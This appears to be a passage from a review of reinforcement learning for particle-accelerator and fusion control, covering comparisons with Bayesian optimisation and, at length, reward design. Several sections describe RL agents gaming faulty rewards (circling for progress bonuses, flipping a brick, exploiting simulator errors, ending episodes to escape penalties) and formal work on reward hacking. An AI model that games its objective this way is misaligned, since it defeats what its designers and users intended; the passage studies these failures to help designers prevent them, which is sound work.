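The RL policy's advantage was much smaller on the real machine. It beat Bayesian optimisation in 13 of 22 trials, and if the two methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about a quarter of the time. The policy succeeded in 12 trials and Bayesian optimisation in 10. The difference in speed is more convincing. Among successful trials, the policy reached the target in a median of 12 steps and Bayesian optimisation in 45, which is roughly 2 to 4 minutes against 8 to 15 at 10 to 20 seconds a step.

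Both the policy and Bayesian optimisation were less accurate on ARES than in the simulation that matched it more closely. Kaiser and colleagues write that Bayesian optimisation performed almost identically in simulation and on the machine, while the policy got worse, which is true if the comparison is with their first set of simulations. But before each shift on ARES they centred the beam in the quadrupoles, because Bayesian optimisation struggles when the beam starts off the screen. The closer match is therefore the simulation with a centred beam and a realistic screen, where Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 85% of trials, against 45% on ARES. Part of the reason for the lower accuracy may be that the policy had only 50 steps on ARES and Bayesian optimisation 75, compared with 150 for each in simulation.

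The centring helped Bayesian optimisation more than it helped the policy. Kaiser and colleagues estimate from further simulations that without it, the policy's results would have been 5% to 33% worse and Bayesian optimisation's results 12% to 121% worse. The policy could usually bring a lost beam back within a few steps, although its training had never included false readings from an empty screen.

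The team also compared the policy with expert operators. In 2022, they claimed "close to human-level performance" in the abstract and said in their slides that the policy was up to four times faster. In the 2024 comparison, the policy consistently produced beams comparable to the operators' in less time.

*Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the comparison, tested the policy as a feedback controller in simulation. When the incoming beam changed suddenly after 40 steps, the policy recovered in about the time a normal tuning run takes, whereas Bayesian optimisation kept relying on measurements that no longer applied. The policy also coped with a failed quadrupole, although its training had included no such failure. In rare cases, though, its commands oscillated around the target. Retraining from different random seeds did not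 stop this, and the team did not find the cause.

### When the upfront work pays off

Kaiser and colleagues are unusually direct about the expert work their policy required. RL needs specialists in both RL and accelerators to design the reward and the way the policy interacts with the machine, tune the training settings and get the result to work outside the simulator. A large error in the calibration of the beam's energy could also make the policy fail. Bayesian optimisation needs little expertise because good open-source versions exist, and it keeps working when someone rearranges the magnets.

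They therefore recommend RL for a task that operators perform regularly on a stable machine, where faster and better tuning justifies the work. For a new accelerator, or a task that comes up only a few times, they recommend Bayesian optimisation. They don't report how many hours of work either method took, so a reader can't calculate how often a task must recur to justify using RL.

Starting Bayesian optimisation with 100 samples from a similar task also speeds it up, and that is four orders of magnitude fewer samples than RL training needs. In his thesis, Kaiser instead tries to reduce the effort RL takes. He retrained policies for other magnet arrangements at ARES with the same reward and settings, and trained others on randomised arrangements so that they need little or no retraining. He still names engineering as the main difficulty keeping RL out of day-to-day operation.

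### Learning on the accelerator itself

ARES was too slow to train on, but at KARA, an electron storage ring in Karlsruhe, a bunch of electrons goes round 2.7 million times a second. In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) trained a policy there directly on the beam.

When KARA's injection magnets fire, they knock the stored bunches off course, and the bunches swing from side to side about 700,000 times a second. The policy has to damp these betatron oscillations by giving the bunch a small sideways kick on every turn. An existing classical controller, the finite impulse response (FIR) filter, computes each kick as a weighted sum of the last few measured positions. Engineers usually tune the weights by hand.

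Scomparin and colleagues compared three rewards that penalize the bunch's distance $x$ from its normal orbit: $-|x|$, $-x^2$, and $-\tanh(x^2)$, which levels off at large distances. They judged every policy by its measured damping rate, not by the reward it was trained on, so the comparison directly tests the choice of reward. The policies trained on all three rewards damped the oscillation faster than the FIR filter, and so did policies with different numbers of neurons. The best policy used $-x^2$ and 12 neurons.

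The reward could be computed after each episode instead of in real time. The hardware records the policy's observations and actions over 2,048 turns, which take less than a thousandth of a second. An ordinary computer then calculates the reward from this record with a few lines of Python and updates the network, so the researchers could change the reward without reprogramming the fast electronics. As another safeguard, they made the episodes short enough that a bad policy would not have time to lose the beam.

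Most of the expert design went into the signal path. An analogue circuit combines the signals from four electrodes into a horizontal position, and a purpose-built digitiser samples it. Programmable logic picks out one bunch, corrects the gain and offset, and passes the last eight positions to the network. Two positions would fully describe an ideal oscillation, but the designers used eight to average out noise. The loop takes 2.8 microseconds from measurement to kick, which works out to a delay of seven or eight turns, or almost two full oscillations. The network has to time its kicks correctly despite this delay, which is also the main problem in tuning an FIR filter.

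With 12 neurons, the network has about 120 parameters, and without its one non-linear step it would be an FIR filter. Its inputs are the kind a control engineer would choose. The team checked the algorithm and the inputs on a simulated oscillator before trying them on the beam.

Training took 100 updates and 260 seconds, of which the beam accounted for 0.076 seconds. The rest went mostly on moving data and waiting for the injection magnets, which fire once a second. Training on the simple simulator took 137 seconds, so learning on the machine saved no time in this case. But it let the policy learn to handle a shift in the beam's position, caused by a leaking magnetic field, that the simulator did not include. The score levelled off after about 50 updates, but a second sensor showed the damping still improving at 100. Noise in the measured position adds a constant penalty, which masks small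 gains in the score.

According to the abstract, the performance was comparable to the commercial system's, but according to the results, every policy beat it. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, notes both statements. The filter's performance varied with the beam current, and an FIR filter with weights chosen by an algorithm would be a harder test. The researchers repeated the training as the current fell by 20% and got similar scores. This suggests that retraining is reliable, but it doesn't show how well a single policy would tolerate the change.

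### A cyclotron in 2025, and language models

In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) trained policies for Injector 2, a proton cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They trained first on a neural network fitted to about 63 days of archived operating data, then for several hours on the machine itself.

The policy could adjust the main magnet current, the voltage of one accelerating cavity and twelve trim coils, which correct the field locally. The reward relied mainly on eight probes that measure whether the protons arrive in step with the accelerating voltage. It also discouraged heavy use of the trim coils, so that the policy would correct overall conditions before local errors. Operators scanned the main settings by hand to find safe limits. The team trained with a weak beam of 20 µA to limit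 radioactive activation, and the policies still worked at up to 800 µA. A brief, hand-designed overshoot of the requested magnet setting cut the time the field takes to settle by almost a factor of six.

Each configuration needed a few hours of training. Of the four configuration changes that the team timed, operators had made three in about 10 minutes each and the hardest in 47 minutes. Operators still set up and optimised the machine each morning before the policy took over. The policy's contribution was to keep losses low overnight while the machine drifted.

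Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler (2025) tried to avoid this engineering in *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language*. They argue that the best tuning algorithms need experts for every new task, and had language models tune part of an accelerator from a written description of the goal. These models do the tuning themselves, unlike language models that write rewards for RL. The paper is a proof of principle that compares the models with Bayesian optimisation and an RL policy. The approach needs no training and no reward, but someone still has to write the prompt, and the section on the tuning scheme and prompt design in Kaiser's thesis is eight pages long.

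## Agents that exploited faulty rewards in simulation

On ARES, Kaiser gave every worsening of the beam double weight, so that a policy could not gain reward by spoiling the beam and then restoring it. This guarded against a reward loophole, a way to score highly under the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. Loopholes in simulated control tasks mostly have one of four causes: a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly by going in circles, a measurement that poorly represents the goal, an error in the simulated physics, or a penalty that makes ending the run score higher than continuing. Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Designers usually describe what went wrong in a sentence or a paragraph, without reporting how often it happened.

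### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An untrained agent is very unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance, so they also rewarded progress towards it. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles near its starting point, earning reward during the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

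In an invented example, the goal is 1,000 m away and the bicycle receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 and ends the episode. Each lap of a circle with a 30 m radius earns 60. After 17 laps, a circling bicycle has earned more than one that rode straight to the goal, and it can keep circling indefinitely.

If the discount factor makes distant rewards count for almost nothing, however, riding straight scores higher, because circling earns only about a third as much reward per metre. Circling is then a habit that an unskilled agent falls into because it earns some reward, even though the reward function favours riding straight. A designer who checks only which policy is optimal would miss this problem.

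Kaiser's reward and the bicycle's differ only in the factor that multiplies losses. With a factor of 0, the invented lap earns 60. Ignoring discounting, it earns nothing with a factor of 1 and loses 60 with Kaiser's factor of 2. Ng, Harada and Russell used the bicycle as an example in 1999 when they presented potential-based shaping. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total for every ride from the same start, so circling gains nothing over any other route. This requires the discount factor in their formula. Without it, a lap that begins towards the goal still earns a small net reward, because the gain comes before the loss and is discounted less.

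Randløv and Alstrøm mention the circling in a brief remark about their early trials. The remark is good evidence that the loophole existed, but not that the missing penalty was its only cause.

### The arm that flipped the brick

A reward component often scores something easy to compute in place of the thing the designer cares about. In Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, a simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only a finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produced one. The team therefore paid for intermediate stages, at every step while they lasted:

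| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | up to 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Brick held, and moving towards the stacking position | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues list in one sentence the failures they met while designing these components, and they show examples in a video. In one failure, the arm flipped the brick over and collected the reward for grasping it, because the program measured the brick's height at the wrong point. They do not say which point, but if it was on the underside, turning the brick upside down would have raised it without a grasp.

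In another, the arm picked up the brick but would not stack it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. Suppose that 100 steps remain, that placing the brick takes 10 steps without reward, and that a dropped brick earns nothing. Under the published reward values, holding the brick just above its target earns up to 50, and a successful stack earns 90. An arm that succeeds half the time can expect only 45 from trying to stack, so it does better to keep holding until its success rate exceeds about 56%, but it can only improve at stacking by trying.

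The arm also learned grasps that earned the early rewards but made stacking impossible. Popov and colleagues warn that a small mistake in a shaped reward can make learning fail completely. As an alternative, they started each episode at a random point along a run by an already trained controller, and the arm learned the whole task in a million steps from the plain reward for success. This reward has no intermediate stages to exploit, but the method requires a controller that can already do the task or a human demonstration of it.

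*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar mistake in its collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms are not RL, but they keep and vary the candidates that score best on a fitness function, which plays the part of the reward. Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. They had grown into long poles with a heavy top, which fell over and swung the bottom block into the air. The scores looked like success, and Krcah found the fault by watching the creatures move.

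### Errors in the simulated physics

A simulator approximates physics in small time steps, and a search for high scores can find the places where the approximation fails. Lehman and colleagues describe four such cases in enough detail to show how each one happened.

| Researcher | What the search was meant to produce | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Sims, 1994 | Fast swimmers | Creatures that twitched small body parts and gained energy from integration errors in the simulated motion |
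| Cheney and colleagues | Soft robots that move over the ground | Tiny robots that sank into the floor and bounced |
| Feldt, 1997 | Gentle braking for aircraft landing on a carrier | Forces so large that the computer recorded them as zero |
| Punch and physicists | Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space |

Sims used the Euler method, which in its simple form assumes that velocity stays constant during each time step. For a swinging limb, modelled as a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by $1 + (\omega h)^2$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second and $h$ is the length of the step. With steps of 0.01 s, a limb that swings once a second gains 0.4% in energy per step, and one that swings five times a second gains about 10%. Slow motion looks normal, so a programmer who tests the simulator with ordinary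 movements may miss the error, but a search that rewards speed is likely to move towards rapid twitching.

Cheney's simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. In a single long step, the bottom cells of a very small robot could pass through the floor before the program checked for a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, which drove the robot along. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, added damping at the ground and changed how the time step was set.

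Suspiciously good results can reveal an exploit, as they did in Feldt's case. His program scored solutions by the stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, so a recorded force of zero earned a perfect score. He expected a difficult search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the search algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. In Punch's case, the physicists corrected their energy model to keep the atoms apart, but the results of the next search broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

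In these stories, as in Krcah's, the search maximised or minimised something without a sensible limit, such as speed, height, stress or energy. Most of the tokamak rewards score the distance to a target, so a simulator error that overshoots the target brings no extra reward. This leaves fewer ways to exploit the simulator, but a policy could still reach the target by means that would fail on the real machine.

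Speeding up a simulator can again give agents more room to exploit its errors. Loosening the error tolerance of the equation solver in TCV's simulator from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ made the simulator two to three times faster. Tracey and colleagues say this did not significantly affect the simulated control results. They also note that policies in training reach plasma states at the limits of physical plausibility, where the solver takes longer to find a solution. Training therefore runs the simulator in conditions that ordinary use would seldom test.

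### When quitting is the best policy

Many control rewards are penalties, such as the negative of the tracking error at each step. If the episode can end early, ending it stops these penalties, so designers add a penalty for termination. The right size for that penalty depends on the other settings.

Suppose a policy loses 1 at every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and 200 steps remain. Carrying on costs

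$$\sum_{t=0}^{199} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{200}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 87.$$

If the penalty for termination is 50, the policy does best by crashing immediately. The table gives the penalty for continuing in other cases.

| Steps left | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 49 |
| 100 | 63 | 95 |
| 200 | 87 | 181 |
| No limit | 100 | 1,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a termination penalty of 50, the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode early whenever 70 or more steps remain. With fewer steps left it would continue, so a test that started near the end of an episode would not reveal the problem. A penalty above 100 removes the incentive to quit however long the episode is. But if the designer raises the discount factor to 0.999 to make the policy plan further ahead, a penalty just over 100 is too small for an episode with 200 steps left.

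The incentive to quit is also strongest for a bad policy. A policy that has learned to lose only 0.5 per step would have a discounted loss of about 43 over 200 more steps, which is less than the penalty of 50 for quitting. A policy early in training that loses 1 per step does better by quitting, but it then misses the practice that would have made continuing worthwhile.

This calculation shows which behavior such a reward makes optimal, but not how often training produces that behavior. In a similar case, Reda and colleagues trained a simulated walker without a bonus for staying upright, and it pitched forward, which ended the episode. Escaping penalties is one possible explanation, but falling forward may also have earned the walker some reward for speed.

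A designer can remove the incentive to end an episode early by never giving negative rewards for ordinary steps. On TCV, each step earns between 0 and 0.01, so ending a discharge early never increases the total reward. With the discount factor of 0.99, all future reward is worth at most 1. A large penalty for termination is still useful, because a policy that controls the plasma badly earns almost nothing and would lose almost nothing by disrupting it. At KARA, where every turn brought a penalty, Scomparin and colleagues used fixed-length episodes that were too short for a bad policy to lose the beam, so it could not end an episode early.

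Positive rewards create the opposite problem. A policy may learn only to survive, as happened in the EAST simulation, where the designers added a bonus to draw the plasma away from the wall.

### A formal definition

Researchers often call the exploitation of a faulty reward reward hacking or reward gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the designer wrote down. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

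$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of a policy. In other words, it is possible to improve the proxy score and make the real result worse.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. The proxy and the owner's reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot's and owner's preferences are never reversed, provided that the robot either cleans a room or does not, with nothing in between.

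The result changes if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and the kitchen, and another cleans the attic and, half the time, the bedroom. The owner values the first at 2 and the second at 1.5, but the proxy scores them 1 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose at random, a proxy is safe in their sense only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. For a limited set of policies, useful safe proxies always exist.

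Their proof covers systems with finite numbers of states and actions, whereas plasma control uses continuous voltages. Unhackability is also a very strict standard, as they acknowledge. TCV's default and stricter shape rewards are hackable with respect to each other because they can rank a steadily inaccurate policy and an erratic one in opposite orders, even though neither policy exploits a flaw in the rewards. A hackable pair may also cause no harm, since training may never find the policies that the rewards rank differently.

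Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately wrote imperfect proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some runs, the true and proxy rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who watches only the training score would miss this collapse. Skalse and colleagues recommend using RL to produce a policy in a safe setting and having people validate the policy before use. The LIGO team did this by testing each policy against simulated disturbances before running it on the interferometer.

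*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward for some reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy score does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This suits control engineering better because engineers can use the existing controller as the reference and test whether the new one is worse, although someone still has to define "worse".

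### Loopholes and real apparatus

There are few confirmed exploits among the published controllers for large machines. In one of the clearest, some LIGO policies put extra control action into frequencies that no reward component scored, until Buchli and colleagues added a component that scored them.

The main reports from TCV concern exploits that the designers expected. Tracey and colleagues feared that policies trained on chunks would drive the coils hard before each reset, or make large swings in the coil currents to smooth over the mismatch between one chunk and the next. They said these swings might cause problems that the simulator does not model. Both exploits would be versions of the quitting problem, since a penalty that falls after the episode ends does not count. The critic cannot correct this if its training data never include what happens afterward.

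They saw neither behaviour. Besides running some simulators on the whole discharge, they suggest widening the range of starting states so that the chunks overlap. Their evidence is reasonably direct for one task, because they could run the finished policy through a full simulated discharge and check the joins between chunks. It is less informative about tasks with longer or more numerous chunks.

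Degrave and colleagues had already steered policies away from conditions that they knew the simulator modeled badly. Their program also checked the termination rules at the small simulation steps between the policy's decisions, so a policy could not briefly break a limit and recover undetected before its next decision. These precautions work only for errors that the designers know about, and the designers in Lehman and colleagues' four physics stories would not have known about theirs in advance.

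The risk may grow with more ambitious objectives. Degrave and colleagues suggest that future "underspecified objectives" could lead to plasmas that maximise performance or even power production. Such a reward would not level off at a target, so any simulator error that raised the predicted power would also raise the reward. The DIII-D policy for avoiding tearing modes was a small step in this direction, since it raised predicted pressure without a target.

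### Why few exploits reach print

Designers look for loopholes by watching the simulated behaviour after a training run, then change a term or a limit and train again. The paper gives the final reward, and readers cannot tell from it which terms were repairs. The EAST controller's rule on the spread of solenoid currents, for example, could have been planned from the start or added after a policy misused the solenoid. The same would be true of LIGO's fourth component if Buchli and colleagues had not explained its origin.

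Lehman and colleagues describe the same habit among researchers who use evolutionary search. These researchers treat an exploit as a distraction from their research question, fix the bug and carry on, so the stories survive mainly in conversation. To gather them, the organisers sent a call to mailing lists and published 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They chose these for interest, so the collection shows that many kinds of exploit occur but not how common they are.

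Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most RL studies report results on standard benchmarks with rewards that someone else wrote, and that specifying the reward becomes a major factor in a project's success only in real applications. A benchmark's designers have usually fixed the obvious loopholes before anyone else uses it.

The lack of reported exploits on tokamaks and accelerators is therefore weak evidence that few occurred. Sorokin and colleagues ran several hundred preliminary training runs for DIII-D and published eight. Some of the others may have ended in exploits, or they may all have failed for ordinary reasons. A short log of rejected rewards, with a sentence on what each policy did, would take little work and would settle such questions.

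## How people tune rewards, and programs that do it for them

Designers seldom publish the rewards they rejected, but researchers have asked some of them how they designed the ones they kept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on RL for self-driving cars and examined ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the teams. Eight teams described their design process. All eight had written a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

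Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. These settings depend on one another. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 gave a planning horizon of 10 ms on TCV and 100 ms in the EAST simulation, so a reader can't work out the horizon from the discount factor without the time step.

### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make without settling on a learning algorithm.

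| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Two trips that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards scored a trip that crashes halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
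| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the policy learns because it pays | One mild case, a racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that earns no score, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Redundant outcomes | One outcome scored twice, such as collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes made to help the algorithm learn | 8 of 8 teams |
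| Incomplete description | Missing reward terms, terminations, discount factor or time step | 9 of 10 papers |

They treat a failure on shaping, preferences, risk or loopholes as a fault in the reward, and a failure on any other check as a warning. Finding no catastrophic loopholes did not reassure them much, because they suspect that trial and error had already removed the obvious ones.

The one paper with a thorough description still failed the preference check, though the description made the fault easy to find. Its reward added the car's speed in km/h ten times a second and subtracted 100 for hitting another vehicle. A car that drives 500 m at 60 km/h earns 18,000. If it then spends a second in the wrong lane, losing 1,000, and crashes, it keeps 16,900, while a parked car earns nothing.

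According to Knox and colleagues, trial and error is legitimate when a designer tunes shaping terms that are kept separate from the true reward, or when a policy's behaviour shows that the reward left out something that matters. LIGO's extra reward component for high frequencies is an example of the second. Most control rewards, however, add the goal and the shaping terms into one sum, so nobody can tell afterwards which kind of change the designer made.

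### The crash rate that a reward implies

The risk check compares a gamble with a safe default. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip. If a car succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and staying parked score the same when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Any policy that succeeds more often than this $p$ scores better than not driving, so the designer has accepted a crash risk of $1-p$, usually without calculating it.

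In one of the ten papers, Isele and colleagues trained a car to turn at an intersection. The reward was −0.01 for every 0.2 s step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 s and that the episode ends after 20 s.

| Trip | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked for 20 s | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1.0 |
| Gets across in 4 s | 20 steps × −0.01, plus 1 | 0.8 |
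| Crashes after 2 s | 10 steps × −0.01, minus 10 | −10.1 |

Solving for $p$ gives $9.1/10.9 \approx 0.83$, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. That is about five successful turns and half a failed one per collision, or 0.11 km, since each turn is about 20 m long.

The team also used a 60 s time limit for intersections with a blocked view. A parked car then loses 3 instead of 1, and by the same arithmetic, driving with a crash on one trip in three scores better than staying parked. The longer limit doubles the accepted crash risk even though the collision penalty is the same. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Isele's team used, the accepted risk in the 20 s case is about one crash in eight trips, so the conclusion still holds.

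The audit's figures imply that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US drive very roughly 2,000 km between police-reported crashes. To hold the car to that standard, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. The comparison is loose, since the human figure covers all kinds of road and this task is a single turn through traffic, but no plausible correction for that difference would close the gap.

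Designers have a reason to keep penalties lenient. A car that has not yet learned to drive crashes often, so under a severe penalty it earns the most reward by staying parked, and it learns nothing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. The second method, a reward schedule, may be harder to carry out than it sounds, since the one that Tracey and colleagues tried on a plasma in 2023 barely beat the default.

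The check needs only a safe default and two outcomes, so it would also work for controlling a plasma. The default might be to end the discharge early in a controlled way, and the check would give the chance of disruption at which further control stops being worthwhile. The tokamak teams don't report making this calculation.

### Overfitting a reward

Knox and colleagues worried that a reward tuned by trial and error suits only the algorithm its designer used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this concern on a very small task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward for this task consists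 of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues took nine possible values for each number in the reward and discarded the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each, using a simple algorithm called Q-learning, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true goal. Then they changed one setting, repeated the experiment and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written.

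| Settings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C (two related algorithms) | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

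A reward's success in one setting is almost no guide to how it ranks in another. One reward was −1 in every state except the best, where it was 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs, its agents spent between 87,000 and 102,000 steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for plasma controllers, for two reasons. Booth and colleagues counted success over all of training, so a reward that produced the right behaviour slowly ranked below one that produced it quickly, whereas a tokamak team cares mainly about the finished policy. Random differences between runs also lower a rank correlation, and averaging over ten runs removes only some of them. The result is still a reason to be cautious about reusing a published reward. Subbotin and colleagues, for example, changed the discount factor when they used the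 TCV curve on DIII-D.

### Thirty people and the same small task

Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people from four US research universities. They count the participants as experts, though the group ranged from a postdoctoral researcher to advanced undergraduates, and passing a course that covered RL in depth was enough to qualify. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

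The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers computed the optimal policy for each participant's final reward and checked whether it did as well on the true goal as any policy could. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards passed, but only 47% passed with food and water as far apart as possible. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed at least in the adjacent-corner layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms.

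The recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest why. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The agent collects its reward on every step, so the best policy under these values is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each judgement sounds sensible.

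A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The steps there earn 0.3 each, and ten steps of eating earn 1 each. Thirst then sets in, and the nine steps back earn −1 each. The total is $2.7 + 10 - 9 = 3.7$ over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, while staying at the water earns 0.2 to 0.3 a step. The agent also often gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

Scoring each state on its own does more harm when the system must pass through poor states to reach a good one than when it can stay in the best state, as with a plasma that only has to hold its shape. The EAST ramp-up required passing through poor states, so its designers had to add a bonus to get the plasma off the wall.

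All but one of the participants shaped the reward, even though every algorithm available to them could learn from a score given only for not being hungry.

### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

The usual test of a reward is to train a policy on it and watch the result, which is slow and mixes up faults in the reward with faults in the training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that needs no training. A person who knows the task ranks some example runs, the reward ranks the same runs by their totals, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures the agreement. If there are no ties, it is

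$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders.

Their example is again a car, with a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of $9 - 5 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would presumably rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

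The risk check of Knox and colleagues would have examined the one disputed pair. The coefficient gives that pair no more weight than the pair of a safe trip and a crash, which any reward ranks correctly, so a designer who looks only at the coefficient could accept a dangerous reward because it matches people's preferences in the easy cases. The list of disputed pairs is probably more useful than the coefficient.

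Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure on 11 RL practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants picked the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, 93% with the coefficient added, and 95% with a plot of the two rankings added as well. The test was favourable to the measure, because participants did not have to write a reward or produce the "expert" ranking of 12 runs, which came from the task's true score. For a fusion machine, the ranking might be easy to produce, since physicists already have thousands of recorded discharges, good and bad, to put in order.

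### Eureka and its successors

Automatic reward search is older than language models. The 2009 study that introduced Hungry Thirsty found its best reward by trying every combination of values, and by 2019 researchers were tuning the weights of hand-written terms on a large scale. Language models added the ability to write the terms themselves, as computer code.

Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues released in 2023, set the pattern. The loop runs as follows:

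1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy on each one.
3. It scores every policy with a separate measure of success and keeps the reward behind the best.
4. It returns that reward to the language model, with statistics on how each component changed during training, and asks for improved versions.

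In one run, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on the worst never succeeded. This spread shows how much the loop depends on training many policies and discarding most of them.

Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The benchmarks are public, so the training data of Eureka's language model may have included similar rewards. The study also compares the best reward found by a search with a fixed human reward, and readers rarely know how many versions the human tried.

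By 2026, there were many variations on the loop. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic rebuilt 14 methods in a common framework and compared six of them on simulated robots, mostly with 40 trained policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several families of rewards instead of only the winner, did best overall, but none of the others consistently beat the rest. The team also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to the language model mostly adjusting the weights of a sum it had already written. The eight driving teams did much the same by hand.

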